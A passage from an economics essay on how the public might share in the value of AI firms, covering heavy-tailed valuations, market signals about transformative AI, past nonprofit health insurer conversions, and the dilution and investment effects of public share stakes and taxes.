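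Nordhaus's weak dominance is the better description of an AI firm. The firm's value has a finite average, but a valuer still has to judge how slowly the estimate of that average settles as they include more and more extreme successes.

### The world economy as a limit

Shapley (1972) argues in *The Petersburg Paradox* that no rational person would believe the other side of the coin game could pay an infinite prize. If the casino can pay at most about $1 billion, the game's expected value is $31, and a thousandfold increase in the casino's funds raises that by only $10. A skeptic can likewise argue that no AI firm can earn more than the whole world produces, so the mean is finite and infinite values are a mathematical curiosity.

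The skeptic is right about the mean, but its size depends on the limit. The table shows the mean of a Pareto distribution, in multiples of m, when every outcome above a limit counts as the limit.

| Exponent a | Limit 100m | Limit 1,000m | Limit 10,000m | No limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3 |
| 1.1 | 4.7 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 11 |
| 1 | 5.6 | 7.9 | 10.2 | none |
| 0.8 | 8.6 | 15.9 | 27.5 | none |

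At an exponent of 1.5, the limit hardly affects the mean. At an exponent of 1, as in the coin game, raising the limit a hundredfold nearly doubles the mean, and at 0.8 the same increase more than triples it.

World output is roughly $115 trillion a year, but a valuer cannot work out from that figure which limit to use. The extreme success in the example, $14 trillion, equals 1% of world output for about twelve years. If the firm instead kept 5% for twenty years, it would be worth $115 trillion, and with the same 1% chance of that outcome its expected value would be about $1,510 billion rather than $500 billion. If it kept 0.5% for ten years, the expected value would be about $420 billion. Competition, taxes and politics would presumably stop a firm well short of owning everything, but economists have no formula for calculating that limit.

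World output is also not fixed, because transformative AI would raise it. If output grows by 2% a year, the next twenty years add up to about 24 times this year's output. At 11% a year, they add up to about 64 times. So whoever sets the limit has to assume how much AI will change the economy, which is the question the limit was meant to help answer.

### What markets imply about transformative AI

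Even if valuers cannot estimate the probability of transformative AI, investors may already have done so. Several economists have tried to infer that probability from market prices, on the theory that people with money at stake think carefully.

Interest rates looked like the clearest signal of whether markets expect transformative AI. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) that expecting either a boom or a catastrophe should raise long-term interest rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer want to spend some of the money now, so they borrow. People who expect AI to kill everyone see little point in saving. Either way, lenders can charge more. The effect could be large. In the model in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), interest rates settle at about 35% when growth jumps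 to 30% a year. Actual rates have stayed far below that. According to Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), this implies that, if one believes the markets, such AI is not coming for some time.

The bond market then behaved in a way this theory did not predict. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined US government bonds around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields, the interest rates these bonds pay at their current prices, fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the site Metaculus expected general AI sooner, and showed no significant change around the other 13.

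Taken literally, a textbook model would mean that each release lowered expected yearly growth in consumption by about 0.05 percentage points, or cut the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or a world without scarcity, by about 0.1 points. Andrews and Farboodi find these figures surprisingly large and consider other explanations:

- AI may move wealth toward shareholders while the people who buy safe bonds expect to lose income. A model by Maresca, whose abstract appeared in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), has growth rising from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to near zero.
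- The newly rich may save much of their gains, and their demand for safe assets pushes yields down.
- Faster growth may improve the government's finances and make its debt safer, as Kung, Lustig and Paron propose in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (2026). Andrews and Farboodi found little movement in the price of insurance against a US default, which counts somewhat against this idea.

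Their evidence suggests that investors take large effects from AI seriously, but it cannot distinguish between these explanations because the same fall in yields fits both slower and much faster growth. A valuer using the bond market to estimate the probability of extreme success would therefore not know whether falling yields should raise or lower the estimate.

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, use capital spending to infer what companies expect from AI. Spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025, with $755 billion forecast for 2026. If the last dollar of this spending just breaks even, the companies must expect productivity in the AI sector to reach about 2.7 times its earlier level. Wachter and Wachter then allow for a 50% chance of another jump of that size in each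 of two years. Depending on how many jumps occur, AI adds between 5 and 58 percentage points to total economic growth by 2030. From stock prices, they infer about a 4% yearly chance of a further jump after that. Safe interest rates rise by only about half a percentage point in their model, so bond markets could stay calm even with a real chance of a boom.

The 4% is the nearest thing here to a market-implied probability, but it cannot determine a fair payment. It comes from stock prices, so using it to check whether those prices are right would be circular. It also describes the whole economy, not the chance that one lab wins. The 50% is an assumption that Wachter and Wachter chose to represent maximum uncertainty. If the five companies are overbuilding, as telephone companies did in the 1990s, the inferred boom is too large. The same circularity appears in Chen's model, in which AI stocks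 cost more when a singularity is more likely. One could use the model to infer a probability from a stock price, but only after assuming how much of the boom AI companies keep and how much households lose.

### A range of defensible prices

Heavy tails widen the range of defensible payments in both directions, so they do not show that a given price is too low. If extreme success has a 2% chance, the public's tenth of the firm is worth 64. But the chance might as easily be 0.5%, in which case the firm is worth 430 and the fair payment is 43. A payment of 50 lies within that range.

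Other evidence can still show that a price was too low. A valuation of 380 contains a mistake anyone can point out if it leaves out the possibility of extreme success and the valuer gives no reason to think the chance is zero. The same is true of a price if the people who set it ignored a higher offer, or if managers set it while they knew about a breakthrough that the valuer did not.

Where no such evidence exists, whoever runs the process chooses the value within the range. A buyer who hires the valuer can settle on 43 where the seller's valuer would have said 64, and neither valuer will have made an error. The public's payment is then a third smaller because the buyer hired the valuer. The public would be protected if it could buy shares at the same price, as the exchange of cash for a stake requires. If it can only take the money, its payment depends on a number that the valuer chose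 and nobody can check.

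## Nonprofit conversions: what one-time valuations delivered

A charity is an unusual seller because it has no owner who loses money if the price is too low. From the early 1980s, many American nonprofit health insurers converted to for-profit companies or sold themselves to one. Each time, somebody had to value the charity, often before investors had priced it, and stock prices later showed how wrong many of these valuations were. A one-time payment from an AI firm would require the same kind of valuation.

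### What the law requires

The law on charitable assets works in four steps:

1. Nobody owns a nonprofit. Directors run it, but its assets must permanently serve its charitable purpose.
2. A nonprofit may sell its business or become a company, but the value must then go to another charitable use. Under a doctrine called *cy pres*, Norman French for "as close as possible", the new use must resemble the old one, so money from a health plan normally goes to health.
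3. The amount is the fair market value of the whole business. That includes its name, contracts and customers as well as its buildings and cash.
4. A state official checks the price. This is usually the attorney general, who supervises charities, or the insurance commissioner. California gave the job of overseeing health plans to its corporations commissioner.

The charity that receives the money is called a conversion foundation. Grantmakers In Health, an association of health funders, counted more than 134 foundations from health care conversions over fifteen years, with assets of more than $15 billion.

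The rule rests on public support for nonprofit health plans, which paid little or no tax and were the only plans eligible for grants under the federal HMO Act of 1973. (HMOs, or health maintenance organizations, provide care through a chosen group of doctors for a fixed fee.) But regulators often lacked the staff to enforce the rule. *For-Profit Conversions* (Needleman, 1999) describes early hospital deals in which the parties had to keep negotiations secret and could not seek competing bids. State law was also unclear on whether a health insurer was a charity and whether to count only its tangible assets.

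### What the health plans paid

The table gives five conversions in which both the first offer and a later measure of value are known.

| Health plan | First offer | What the charity received | Later measure of value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PacifiCare, 1984 | $360,000 | $360,000 valuation; nonprofit parent kept most of the shares | Company worth $45 million within a year |
| FHP, 1985 | $38.6 million | Sale went through at about that value | Company worth $135 million two years later |
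| Health Net, 1992 | $104–108 million, mostly in installments | $300 million in cash and 80% of the shares | Foundation worth $800–900 million in 1996 |
| Blue Cross of California, 1996 | $100 million | About $3.2 billion in cash and shares | Company sold for $16.4 billion in a 2003 deal |
| CareFirst, 2003 | $1.3 billion in cash and shares | Nothing, because Maryland refused a final offer of $1.37 billion | Regulator's minimum fair value of $1.45–1.65 billion |

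Most of the figures for the three HMOs come from a 1996 article in The American Prospect by a director of Consumers Union, a consumer group that fought several of the deals. PacifiCare's valuation, the most extreme, equaled about a day and a half of the company's 1985 revenue. Growth cannot explain a rise to $45 million in less than a year. Some regulators counted only tangible property, although an HMO's most valuable assets may be its name, contracts with doctors and list of subscribers.

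The public lost less on PacifiCare than those numbers suggest. According to Gasbarre's *PacifiCare Health Systems, Inc*, the company's nonprofit parent, UniHealth America, still held 70% of the shares after the first public offering in May 1985, while insiders held 11%. UniHealth's stake therefore accounted for about $31.5 million of the $45 million.

FHP was sold to its own managers. California's attorney general argued in court that $38.6 million was much too low but failed to stop the sale, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Health Net’s Plan to Shed Nonprofit Status Under Fire*. Health Net's managers then proposed a similar deal, in which they would take control and a new charity, the California Wellness Foundation, would receive $108 million. The accounting firm Ernst & Young had calculated that value under state guidelines. Health Net had earned $42.6 million the year before, so the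 price was about two and a half years' profit.

Only $15 million of the $108 million was cash up front. The rest would come out of Health Net's own earnings over fifteen years. If the debt carried no interest, an investor seeking a 10% annual return would have valued the whole package at about $62 million. The charity would in effect have lent the managers most of the purchase price, risking a loss if the business failed without sharing in the gains if it did well.

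The state rejected the valuation, and several rivals made bids. Health Net turned them all down but had to raise its own offer to $300 million in cash plus 80% of the shares. Thirty-three executives bought the other 20% for $1.5 million. At the price they paid, the foundation's 80% was worth $6 million. By April 1996 the executives' shares were worth about $315 million and the foundation had $800–900 million. The cash alone could not have grown that much in four years, so most of the increase came from the shares.

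Blue Cross of California tried to avoid paying at all. It moved about 90% of its assets into a new listed company, WellPoint, and kept 80% of the shares. Its lawyers argued that it had not converted because the nonprofit still existed. The state approved the arrangement in 1992, and Blue Cross later promised to donate $5 million a year for twenty years. A new corporations commissioner, Gary Mendoza, reopened the case in 1993. Governing's *Stinging the Blues* describes a political fight that took up nearly all of his three years in office and ended with Blue Cross giving up its full value. The money went to two foundations, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation. Mendoza could estimate roughly what the nonprofit's stake was worth from WellPoint's daily stock price, an advantage few regulators have had.

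In New York, the dispute was over who would get the money. Empire Blue Cross became a listed company, WellChoice, in November 2002. An earlier plan would have put its value into a foundation, but a state law gave 95% to the state government instead. *The curious conversion of Empire Blue Cross* describes how the state used the assets to subsidize health care institutions and repay political obligations. The state took its payment in shares and sold them in stages, so it benefited when WellPoint bought WellChoice in 2005 for about $6.5 billion, but holding shares did not protect the original charitable purpose.

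CareFirst, the nonprofit Blue Cross insurer for Maryland, Delaware and Washington, D.C., held what looked like an auction. In early 2001 Trigon, a Virginia insurer, bid $1.3 billion and WellPoint bid $1.2 billion. The Maryland Insurance Administration (2003), the state regulator, found that WellPoint had learned its bid was not competitive, but nobody had asked Trigon to raise its bid. Trigon testified that it would have paid more. WellPoint raised its bid to $1.3 billion and won. In notes from the time, a banker asked, "If this was an auction, how do we go about not choosing highest ..." The regulator concluded that the auction "seemed designed to end in a tie", which let CareFirst's board choose a buyer on grounds other than price.

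The deal would have given CareFirst's executives up to $119 million, according to Insurance Journal's *Delaware Mulls Dissolving CareFirst Affiliation with Blue Cross* (2004). Trigon had resisted such payouts, while WellPoint agreed to fund them. The investment bank that told the board the price was fair would earn $13 million if the sale closed and about $750,000 if it did not.

Steven Larsen, Maryland's insurance commissioner, rejected the sale of CareFirst in March 2003. The legislature then passed a law removing ten of the company's 21 directors, and CareFirst is still a nonprofit.

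### Three causes of underpayment

Prices were low in these cases because insiders set them, nobody bid against the buyer, or the firm grew in ways nobody foresaw. Paying the charity in shares completely solves only the last of these problems.

When insiders buy a nonprofit at too low a price, holding shares reduces the charity's loss in proportion to its stake. The Wellness Foundation held 80% of Health Net, so it received most of the value that the first valuation had missed, but the executives still got their 20% for $1.5 million. A better remedy is to stop insiders from buying at a price they influence. Maryland's law partly does this by barring a nonprofit's officers from receiving anything from a sale except pay for continued work.

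A competing bid helps most when a nonprofit is selling itself to another company. In Colorado, the insurer Anthem first pledged $100 million to a foundation and raised the sum to $155 million after a rival offered that much. Even then the contest was incomplete. Under its contract with Anthem, the Colorado plan would have owed a $6 million fee and half of any gain from accepting a higher bid. Consumer Reports' *Conversion and Preservation of Charitable Assets of Blue Cross and Blue Shield* (2004) recounts that WellPoint withdrew a $266 million bid when the plan would not say whether it would enforce those terms. (Only $10 million more of WellPoint's money would have gone to the foundation.)

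Shares in the buyer are a poor substitute for a second bidder. WellPoint's original offer for CareFirst included up to $850 million of its own stock. PNHP's *Payout from for-profit conversion* (2003), which reproduces a New York Times report, reports that Anthem agreed to buy all of WellPoint for $16.4 billion later in 2003. At that price, $850 million was about 5% of the company. Trigon had testified that it would pay $1.5 billion for CareFirst, which suggests that WellPoint's $1.3 billion offer was $200 million too low. With a 5% stake, the charity would have recovered about $10 million of that, and the rest would have gone to WellPoint's other shareholders.

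Shares in the converted firm work better, because any later buyer has to pay the charity for them. Georgia let its Blue Cross plan convert in 1996 without assessing what the plan owed the public. Consumer groups sued and won a settlement of $70–80 million for a foundation. When WellPoint raised its offer for the company, the foundation's endowment rose to $124 million.

The clearest argument for a continuing stake is that a one-time valuation can miss later growth. PacifiCare's revenue grew by an average of 63% a year from 1985 to 1990, which an honest valuer in 1984 could easily have failed to predict. Virginia accepted $175 million without an independent valuation when Trigon converted, and had no claim on any of the company's growth after that. Anthem bought Trigon in 2002 for $3.5 billion. The public did not lose the whole difference, since Trigon's policyholders had received shares and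 the company had raised new capital.

Some of the gains required no growth. Needleman reports that nonprofit hospitals sold for about eight times their yearly earnings, while the stocks of the large chains that bought them traded at 20 to 21 times theirs. A dollar of hospital profit was therefore worth more than twice as much to investors as soon as the hospital joined a chain. Expected growth explains part of the gap, but a charity paid in cash at eight times earnings got none of the extra value.

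### Foundations that kept shares

The California foundations show how much a stake can bring in and how much a foundation gives up by selling it. In the 1996 restructuring, WellPoint paid $10 a share in cash and gave two new shares for every three old ones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *WellPoint Shareholders OK Blue Cross Merger* (1996). Blue Cross's 80 million shares therefore brought in $800 million in cash and about 53 million new shares. Within a few years, WellPoint's stock price had tripled. By then the two foundations had given away more than $600 million and still had more than $4 billion. If they had kept every share, they would have had roughly $7 billion.

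The foundations could not keep every share because US tax law limits "excess business holdings". A private foundation and its insiders, such as its managers and major donors, may together own at most 20% of a company's voting stock, or 35% if unrelated people control the company. A foundation that receives more as a gift normally has five years to sell the excess, and the IRS can allow five more for unusually large holdings. After that, the foundation owes a yearly tax of 10% of the excess, and a tax of 200% if it still doesn't sell. Since 2018, a foundation has been allowed to own all of a business that gives its profits to charity, but this exception doesn't cover a foundation that shares ownership with investors.

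California partly avoided the problem by creating two foundations. The Endowment was a private foundation, while the HealthCare Foundation was organized under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code and so was not subject to the limit. The HealthCare Foundation held the WellPoint stock, sold it over several years and passed most of the proceeds to the Endowment. The national Blue Cross association, which could withdraw the Blue Cross name, used that power to demand that the old board keep control over stock sales.

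Foundations also sell out of prudence, since a charity with most of its money in one stock could lose its ability to make grants in a single bad year. The Los Angeles Times' *UniHealth Reduces Its PacifiCare Holdings* reported that the UniHealth Foundation sold a million PacifiCare shares in a month for an average of about $35 each, partly "to further diversify its assets". In 2005 the insurer UnitedHealth agreed to buy PacifiCare for $80.05 a share, according to KFF Health News' *UnitedHealth Announces Plans To Acquire PacifiCare for $9.2B*. The foundation's sale was sensible at the time, but it brought in less than half of what those shares would later have brought.

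If a foundation in the imaginary firm example sells half of its 10% stake at a fair price before the outcome is known, it ends up with 27.5 instead of 5 if the firm fails, and 725 instead of 1,400 if the firm is an extreme success. A legal duty to sell within five or ten years therefore turns part of a continuing stake into a one-time payment. The main improvement is the price, which many investors set in an open market instead of one appraiser working for the buyer.

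### When cash was the better deal

HMOs could also fail. Maxicare was one of the first in California to become for-profit, and by 1985 it was the country's largest investor-owned HMO, with yearly revenue of $316.7 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Maxicare Benefits From Change in Law*. It filed for bankruptcy in 1989. A charity that had held Maxicare stock until then would have lost most of that investment. Health Net lost $60 million in 1987 and 1988, which used up two-thirds of its cash reserves.

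Even successful companies' shares can fall at the wrong time. The holdings of PacifiCare's former chief executive were worth about $120 million when UnitedHealth bought the company and about $85 million months later, the Orange County Business Journal reported. In a study, the health economist Carl Schramm recommended that Maryland demand cash for CareFirst or protection against a fall in the stock, according to KFF Health News' *CareFirst’s Plan To Convert to For-Profit Status*. WellPoint's first offer included some protection: if its shares fell below $70, it could make up the difference with notes, a form of debt. In the six months to February 2003, the stocks of comparable Blue Cross companies fell from 17.1 to 13.3 times expected earnings, and WellPoint's final offer was entirely in cash.

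The surviving case studies probably make one-time cash payments look worse than they were. Campaigners collected many of them to show that regulators had accepted too little money, and each of the four early HMOs in The American Prospect's list had at least tripled in value within two years. Companies that collapsed after converting were less likely to appear in such collections. But the selection can also hide bad deals, since nobody recorded a fair value for plans that converted without any scrutiny. Calculating the average underpayment would require the later value of every converted plan, including the failures, and the published cases cover only a small fraction of them.

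### What carries over to AI firms

The law covers few AI firms because it protects the public only when a charity gives something up, as OpenAI's nonprofit did in the restructuring that two attorneys general reviewed in 2025. A lab that has always been a for-profit company owes nothing under these rules, no matter how much it has benefited from public research or other people's writing.

The record is more useful as evidence about valuation. Blackstone (2003), the investment firm Maryland hired, first valued CareFirst at between $1.35 billion and $2.25 billion, so the top of its range was two-thirds higher than the bottom. CareFirst was an established insurer with steady customers and several listed competitors to compare it with. The range for an AI lab should be wider because its possible outcomes have a heavy tail. CareFirst's chief executive testified that he had relied on the regulator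 to set the final price, but the Maryland Insurance Administration regarded its appraisal as a check on the price that could not replace a vigorous auction. An attorney general's appraisal of an AI lab would have the same limit.

These remedies are harder to use with companies as large as the leading AI labs. Blue Cross of California's $3.2 billion was the largest payment in the table, and OpenAI's $852 billion valuation in March 2026 was more than 250 times as large. Hardly anyone could bid for a whole lab at that price, and competition authorities might block the few companies that could. Selling shares would also be difficult. A private foundation that owned a quarter of a $1.5 trillion company would have to sell about $75 billion of stock to get down to the 20% limit. That is roughly four-fifths of what Anthropic raised in its public offering.

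Control is the other large difference. Maryland's law puts a price on control, since the regulator may add a "control premium" when it values a nonprofit. That is reasonable if money can replace the charity's work, but even for health insurers it did so only in part. Consultants for the Maryland Insurance Administration estimated that a $1 billion foundation could spend $40–47 million a year. They also found that conversion foundations mostly funded clinics and other direct care, because subsidizing insurance, which was closer to what the plans had once done, cost too much. Needleman partly defends the conversions, arguing that competition had already forced many nonprofit insurers to abandon their community role, so the public may have lost little when they converted.

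A nonprofit that controls an AI lab may have a purpose that control serves much better than money, such as deciding whether a dangerous model should be released. If it sold control, it could fund safety research with the proceeds but could no longer order the lab to stop.

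## Shares held by the public: transfer, dilution and the cost of capital

A transfer of shares doesn't require anyone to value the firm, which is the step where many nonprofit conversions went wrong. A public fund that holds a tenth of the imaginary firm gets a tenth of whatever the firm's shares turn out to be worth, even if early valuations were wrong. But the fund's percentage shrinks as the firm sells more shares, and if the government compels the transfer, investors may become less willing to pay for new shares.

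### What dilution costs

Suppose a public fund owns 26% of a firm worth 700. OpenAI's nonprofit held about this fraction of OpenAI after the 2025 restructuring. The fund's holding is worth 182. The firm then sells new shares to investors for 100. The firm is now worth 800 because it has their cash. The fund's percentage falls to 26% × 700/800 = 22.75%, but 22.75% of 800 is also 182, so the fund has lost nothing. If the firm's value later grows tenfold, to 8,000, the fund will have 1,820, while a 26% holding would have been worth 2,080.

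The missing 260 is what the investors' money cost, and without that money the firm might never have reached 8,000. Dilution at a fair price is much like selling part of the holding for cash. Suppose the imaginary firm raises 100 at its fair value of 500 and keeps the money in the bank, so it is worth 100 more in every outcome. A 10% holding then falls to 8.33%.

| Outcome | 10% before the sale | 8.33% after the sale |
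| --- | --- | --- |
| Failure | 5 | 12.5 |
| Ordinary success | 50 | 50 |
| Great success | 200 | 175 |
| Extreme success | 1,400 | 1,175 |
| Expected value | 50 | 50 |

When a firm sells new shares at a fair price, the average value of the public's stake stays the same, but the stake is worth less in the best outcomes and more in the worst. A public that wants the stake as insurance against an AI boom therefore loses some of that insurance with each sale. If a firm sells a tenth of itself in each of six funding rounds, an early 10% holding falls to 5.3%.

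The fund loses money if the firm sells new shares for less than they are worth. Suppose the firm is worth 700 but sells new shares as though it were worth only 350. The investors get 22.2% of it for their 100. The fund's stake falls from 26% to 20.2%, and the value of that stake falls from 182 to 162, so the fund has given the investors 20. Managers could do this to reward friends or themselves, much as Health Net's executives bought their shares cheaply.

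Shareholders can protect themselves against dilution in several ways. One is a right to buy part of every new issue on the same terms as everyone else. To stay at 26%, the fund would have to pay 26 of the 100, so this works only for a fund with cash. Another is a clause that gives the holder extra shares if the firm sells below a fair price. This would have returned the lost 20, but someone has to determine the fair price. The most generous protection guarantees the fund's percentage. The firm gives the fund free shares at every issue, and the fund owns 26% of 800, or 208. The other shareholders pay for the increase of 26, and they will take that into account when deciding whether to raise money at all.

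### Shares as a gift

OpenAI's April 2026 paper proposed a Public Wealth Fund without settling who would fund it. By June the idea of donated shares had reached the president. Axios' *Trump* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promoted public stakes to the administration over the previous year, and that people in the industry had discussed stakes of 1% to 5%. In July the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5%. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*, that stake is worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation of $852 billion, or roughly $125 for each American. Altman wanted Anthropic, Google, Meta and other leading developers to give 5% too. Quartz (2026) noted that it was unclear whether any would agree and that the arrangement might require an act of Congress.

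Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI* (2026) suggested that owners might give away $42.6 billion because a small donation made before a company lists on the stock market costs relatively little and buys a lot of political goodwill. The point about timing is doubtful, because a 5% stake is 5% of every later outcome no matter when the company gives it. An early gift only looks smaller because the price is lower.

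The goodwill could be worth the cost, though. Owners who give away 5% of a company break even if the gift raises its value by 5.3%, or if it removes a 10% chance of a tax that takes half their shares. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, Patterson and Mallaby disagreed about OpenAI's motive. Patterson said the company had plenty of access to capital. Mallaby thought it was short of money and wanted investors to see the government as its ally and future customer. If Mallaby is right, the public would pay for part of its gift through government contracts.

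In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, Bearer-Friend and Polcz criticize a voluntary stake as a trade whose terms Americans may never learn, and warn that this administration or the next could undo it. The two law professors proposed the tax that Sanders turned into a bill, so they are not neutral, but their warning is reasonable. A donor chooses the kind of shares, the size of the gift and the conditions, and the public has no obvious way to enforce a promise to give more.

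### Shares in exchange for a subsidy

A government can also ask for shares when it gives a company money. In August 2025 the United States converted $8.9 billion in grants for the chipmaker Intel into about 10% of the company. The government had promised the money under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes chip factories, but had not yet paid it. According to *Wind of change*, by the blogger betterthanrandom, the government paid $20.47 a share, and the stock was trading at around $120 in 2026. At $120 a share, the stake was worth about $52 billion.

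Taxpayers did very well, since the original grant to Intel would have brought them no shares. Intel's other shareholders gave up a tenth of the company for money the government had already promised it. Companies that expect the government to change terms in this way will value its next promise less.

The return is also a poor guide to what public shareholdings usually earn. Patterson and Mallaby count 30 announced government investments worth $26.7 billion, and Intel is the standout. Its stock rose far more than an index of chip companies. But Mallaby describes a New York Times report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had called technology executives, including Apple's Tim Cook, to urge them to consider Intel when they needed chips. If some customers bought from Intel to please the government, part of the public's gain came from those customers' shareholders.

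Taking shares in exchange for public aid works best with a company that needs help. AI labs have raised tens of billions of dollars from private investors, so a grant gives the government less leverage over them. A lab might still give up shares for federal land, electricity or loan guarantees. But if both sides paid a fair price, the public would be buying a stake, and on average would be no richer than if it had kept what it gave.

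The government's authority to hold such stakes is also in dispute. Patterson described a lawsuit challenging the Intel deal on the grounds that only Congress can authorize the government to become part owner of a listed company. She also mentioned a House bill that would create a legal framework for such investments.

### Shares as a tax

In the 1970s Rudolf Meidner, an economist for Sweden's largest union confederation, proposed collecting a tax in shares. Large firms would issue new shares worth 20% of their profits each year to funds run by the unions. The unions had accepted modest wages at the most profitable firms to make pay more equal across the economy, and Meidner wanted workers to own some of the extra profit this left with shareholders. The firms would keep the cash and could still invest it. In a firm earning 10% a year on its capital, the funds would own half after about 35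 years.

Business owners fought the plan, and Sweden never adopted it in that form. In 1983 the Social Democratic government created five much weaker wage-earner funds, which bought shares on the stock market with money from taxes on profits and payrolls. Each fund could hold only a small part of the votes in any company. After winning the 1991 election, a center-right government abolished the funds and gave much of the money to research foundations. Meidner's original rule would collect nothing from an AI lab that was losing money, however highly investors valued it.

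Altman's own early plan avoided that problem by taxing all large companies. His 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything* proposed an American Equity Fund, which would make a yearly payment to every adult citizen. The fund would be financed by an annual tax of 2.5% on the market value of companies above a certain size, payable in shares, and a tax at the same rate on private land, payable in cash. Private owners would have handed over half of a company after about 27 years. An investor who wanted to earn 10% a year would need the company to earn about 12.8%, but would have little reason to avoid AI in particular because the same tax would apply to every other large company.

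Bernie Sanders's bill takes half at once. Bearer-Friend and Polcz developed the underlying idea, and Sanders introduced the bill in June 2026. The text of the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* works as follows:

1. The tax applies to any company whose AI business takes in more than $200 million a year. AI business includes data centers, chips and other equipment for them, advanced robots, and models trained with at least 10^25 calculations.
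2. A company that also does other things must separate its AI business within 90 days.
3. The AI company issues new shares to a public fund until the fund holds half of every class of its stock.
4. Whenever the company later issues a share to anyone else, including its own staff, it must issue another one to the fund.

The third step solves a problem with last-round valuations, because a company cannot keep the protected preferred shares for its investors and give the public only ordinary ones. Collecting the tax also does not require valuing the company, since a company with 1 billion shares creates another billion. A company that underpays would owe shares as though the rate were 60%.

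The first step covers far more than the AI labs. According to Sanders's summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the fund would hold an estimated $7 trillion, so the companies would have to be worth $14 trillion in total. At their private prices in the spring of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together were worth $1.8 trillion and would have contributed about $0.9 trillion. Most of the rest would have to come from companies such as chipmakers and cloud providers. Public pension funds have large holdings in such companies and would therefore pay part of the tax.

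Separating the businesses in 90 days would be very hard for a company like Google, which uses AI throughout its search engine. Read literally, the bill would also force Microsoft to give up its shares in OpenAI, because a company with any other business could not own part of an AI company. After a separation, shareholders who owned both companies would have reason to shift profits away from the fund. Suppose Google's shareholders owned all of the search business and half of the AI business, and the fund owned the other half. If the AI business sold services worth 100 to the search business for 60, the shareholders would lose 20 on the AI business and gain 40 on the search business, while the fund would lose 20. The bill bars the two companies from sharing directors, which would make such deals harder to arrange, and the fund's own directors could object to them.

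The summary also claims that the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses if their value fell. That is true only in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for the shares. If AI stocks fell by 20%, a $7 trillion fund would lose $1.4 trillion and could pay out less.

### What the matching tax does to investment

The summary calls the tax "one-time", which is accurate for the first transfer. An unexpected tax that is never repeated takes wealth from existing owners but leaves the profit on their next investment unchanged, apart from the half that now belongs to the fund. But the company owes the matching shares every time it raises money.

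Suppose the imaginary firm has already paid the tax. It is worth $500 billion and has 1 billion shares at $500 each, half of them in the fund. To raise $100 billion, it issues 250 million shares to new investors and another 250 million to the fund. There are then 1.5 billion shares in a firm worth $600 billion, so each share is worth $400. The new investors get $100 billion in stock for their $100 billion, but the old private owners' 500 million shares fall from $250 billion to $200 billion, and the fund gains the $50 billion they lose.

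The table shows how the result changes if the firm spends the money on a project and the new investors know what it will be worth.

| Owner | Before | 100 kept as cash | Project worth 150 | Project worth 200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public fund | 250 | 300 | 325 | 350 |
| Existing private owners | 250 | 200 | 225 | 250 |
| New investors | – | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Whole firm | 500 | 600 | 650 | 700 |

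The private owners gain only if a project more than doubles the money invested. A project that turns 100 into 150 is worth doing, but they would lose 25. If they refused it, the fund would miss out too, since each side would have gained 25 without the matching rule. The fund would hold half the votes and profit from the new issue, so the two groups could easily deadlock.

The cost of capital is the return that investors require before they will fund a project. If they want 10% a year, $100 has to become $161 after five years. Under the matching tax, the firm would have to turn it into $322 before its existing owners broke even, a return of about 26% a year. For a ten-year project the figure is about 18%, because the firm has longer to earn the extra money.

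Spending retained earnings, the profits a firm has not paid out, has no such effect. If the firm uses 100 of its own cash to create something worth 150, the fund and the private owners each gain 25. Borrowing also avoids the matching tax. The tax would therefore cost a profitable company like Microsoft little and would be hardest on labs that depend on outside funding. If OpenAI covered its projected $278 billion cash deficit for 2026 to 2030 entirely by selling shares, its private owners would lose $139 billion to the fund. A lab close to collapse would still sell shares, since its owners would rather lose part of their holding than all of it. The tax would mainly discourage expansion that the owners could do without. It would also push labs toward debt, which makes failure more likely, and toward contracts that are legally loans but pay like shares.

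Paying staff in stock would also cost the private owners more than paying them in cash. If the firm gives its engineers 10 in cash, the fund and the private owners each bear 5 of the cost. If it gives them 10 in stock, the private owners bear all 10, because the fund receives matching shares. The same applies to stock awarded before the tax existed if staff receive the shares afterward.

Start-ups below the $200 million threshold would pay nothing, but their investors would take into account that they might later cross it. Suppose a start-up needs an investment of 100 and has a one in ten chance of being worth 1,000, and is otherwise worthless. Its expected value is 100, which just covers the investment. If success triggers the tax, the investors' expected return falls to 50, because the fund takes half of a successful company without sharing the losses on failed ones.

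An essay from the Hoover Institution warns that such policies could discourage investment and entrepreneurship or drive them abroad, and that the damage could be larger in AI than elsewhere because so many other industries use it. The essay gives no estimate. The arithmetic above supports this concern more for the matching rule than for public ownership itself. The cost depends on the percentage the law guarantees.

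| Public's guaranteed share | Loss to existing private owners when the firm raises 100 | What the 100 must become before they gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 5 | 105 |
| 10% | 10 | 111 |
| 25% | 25 | 133 |
| 50% | 50 | 200 |

Without some protection against dilution, a company could pay the tax and then sell its old owners a billion new shares for a penny each, leaving the fund with a third of the company instead of half. A rule that gave the fund extra shares only when the company sold new ones below the market price would prevent this without penalizing ordinary fundraising. For a listed company such as Nvidia, the stock market provides that price every day. Private companies would need an appraisal, with the usual problems of appraisals.

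### Whether the Constitution allows it

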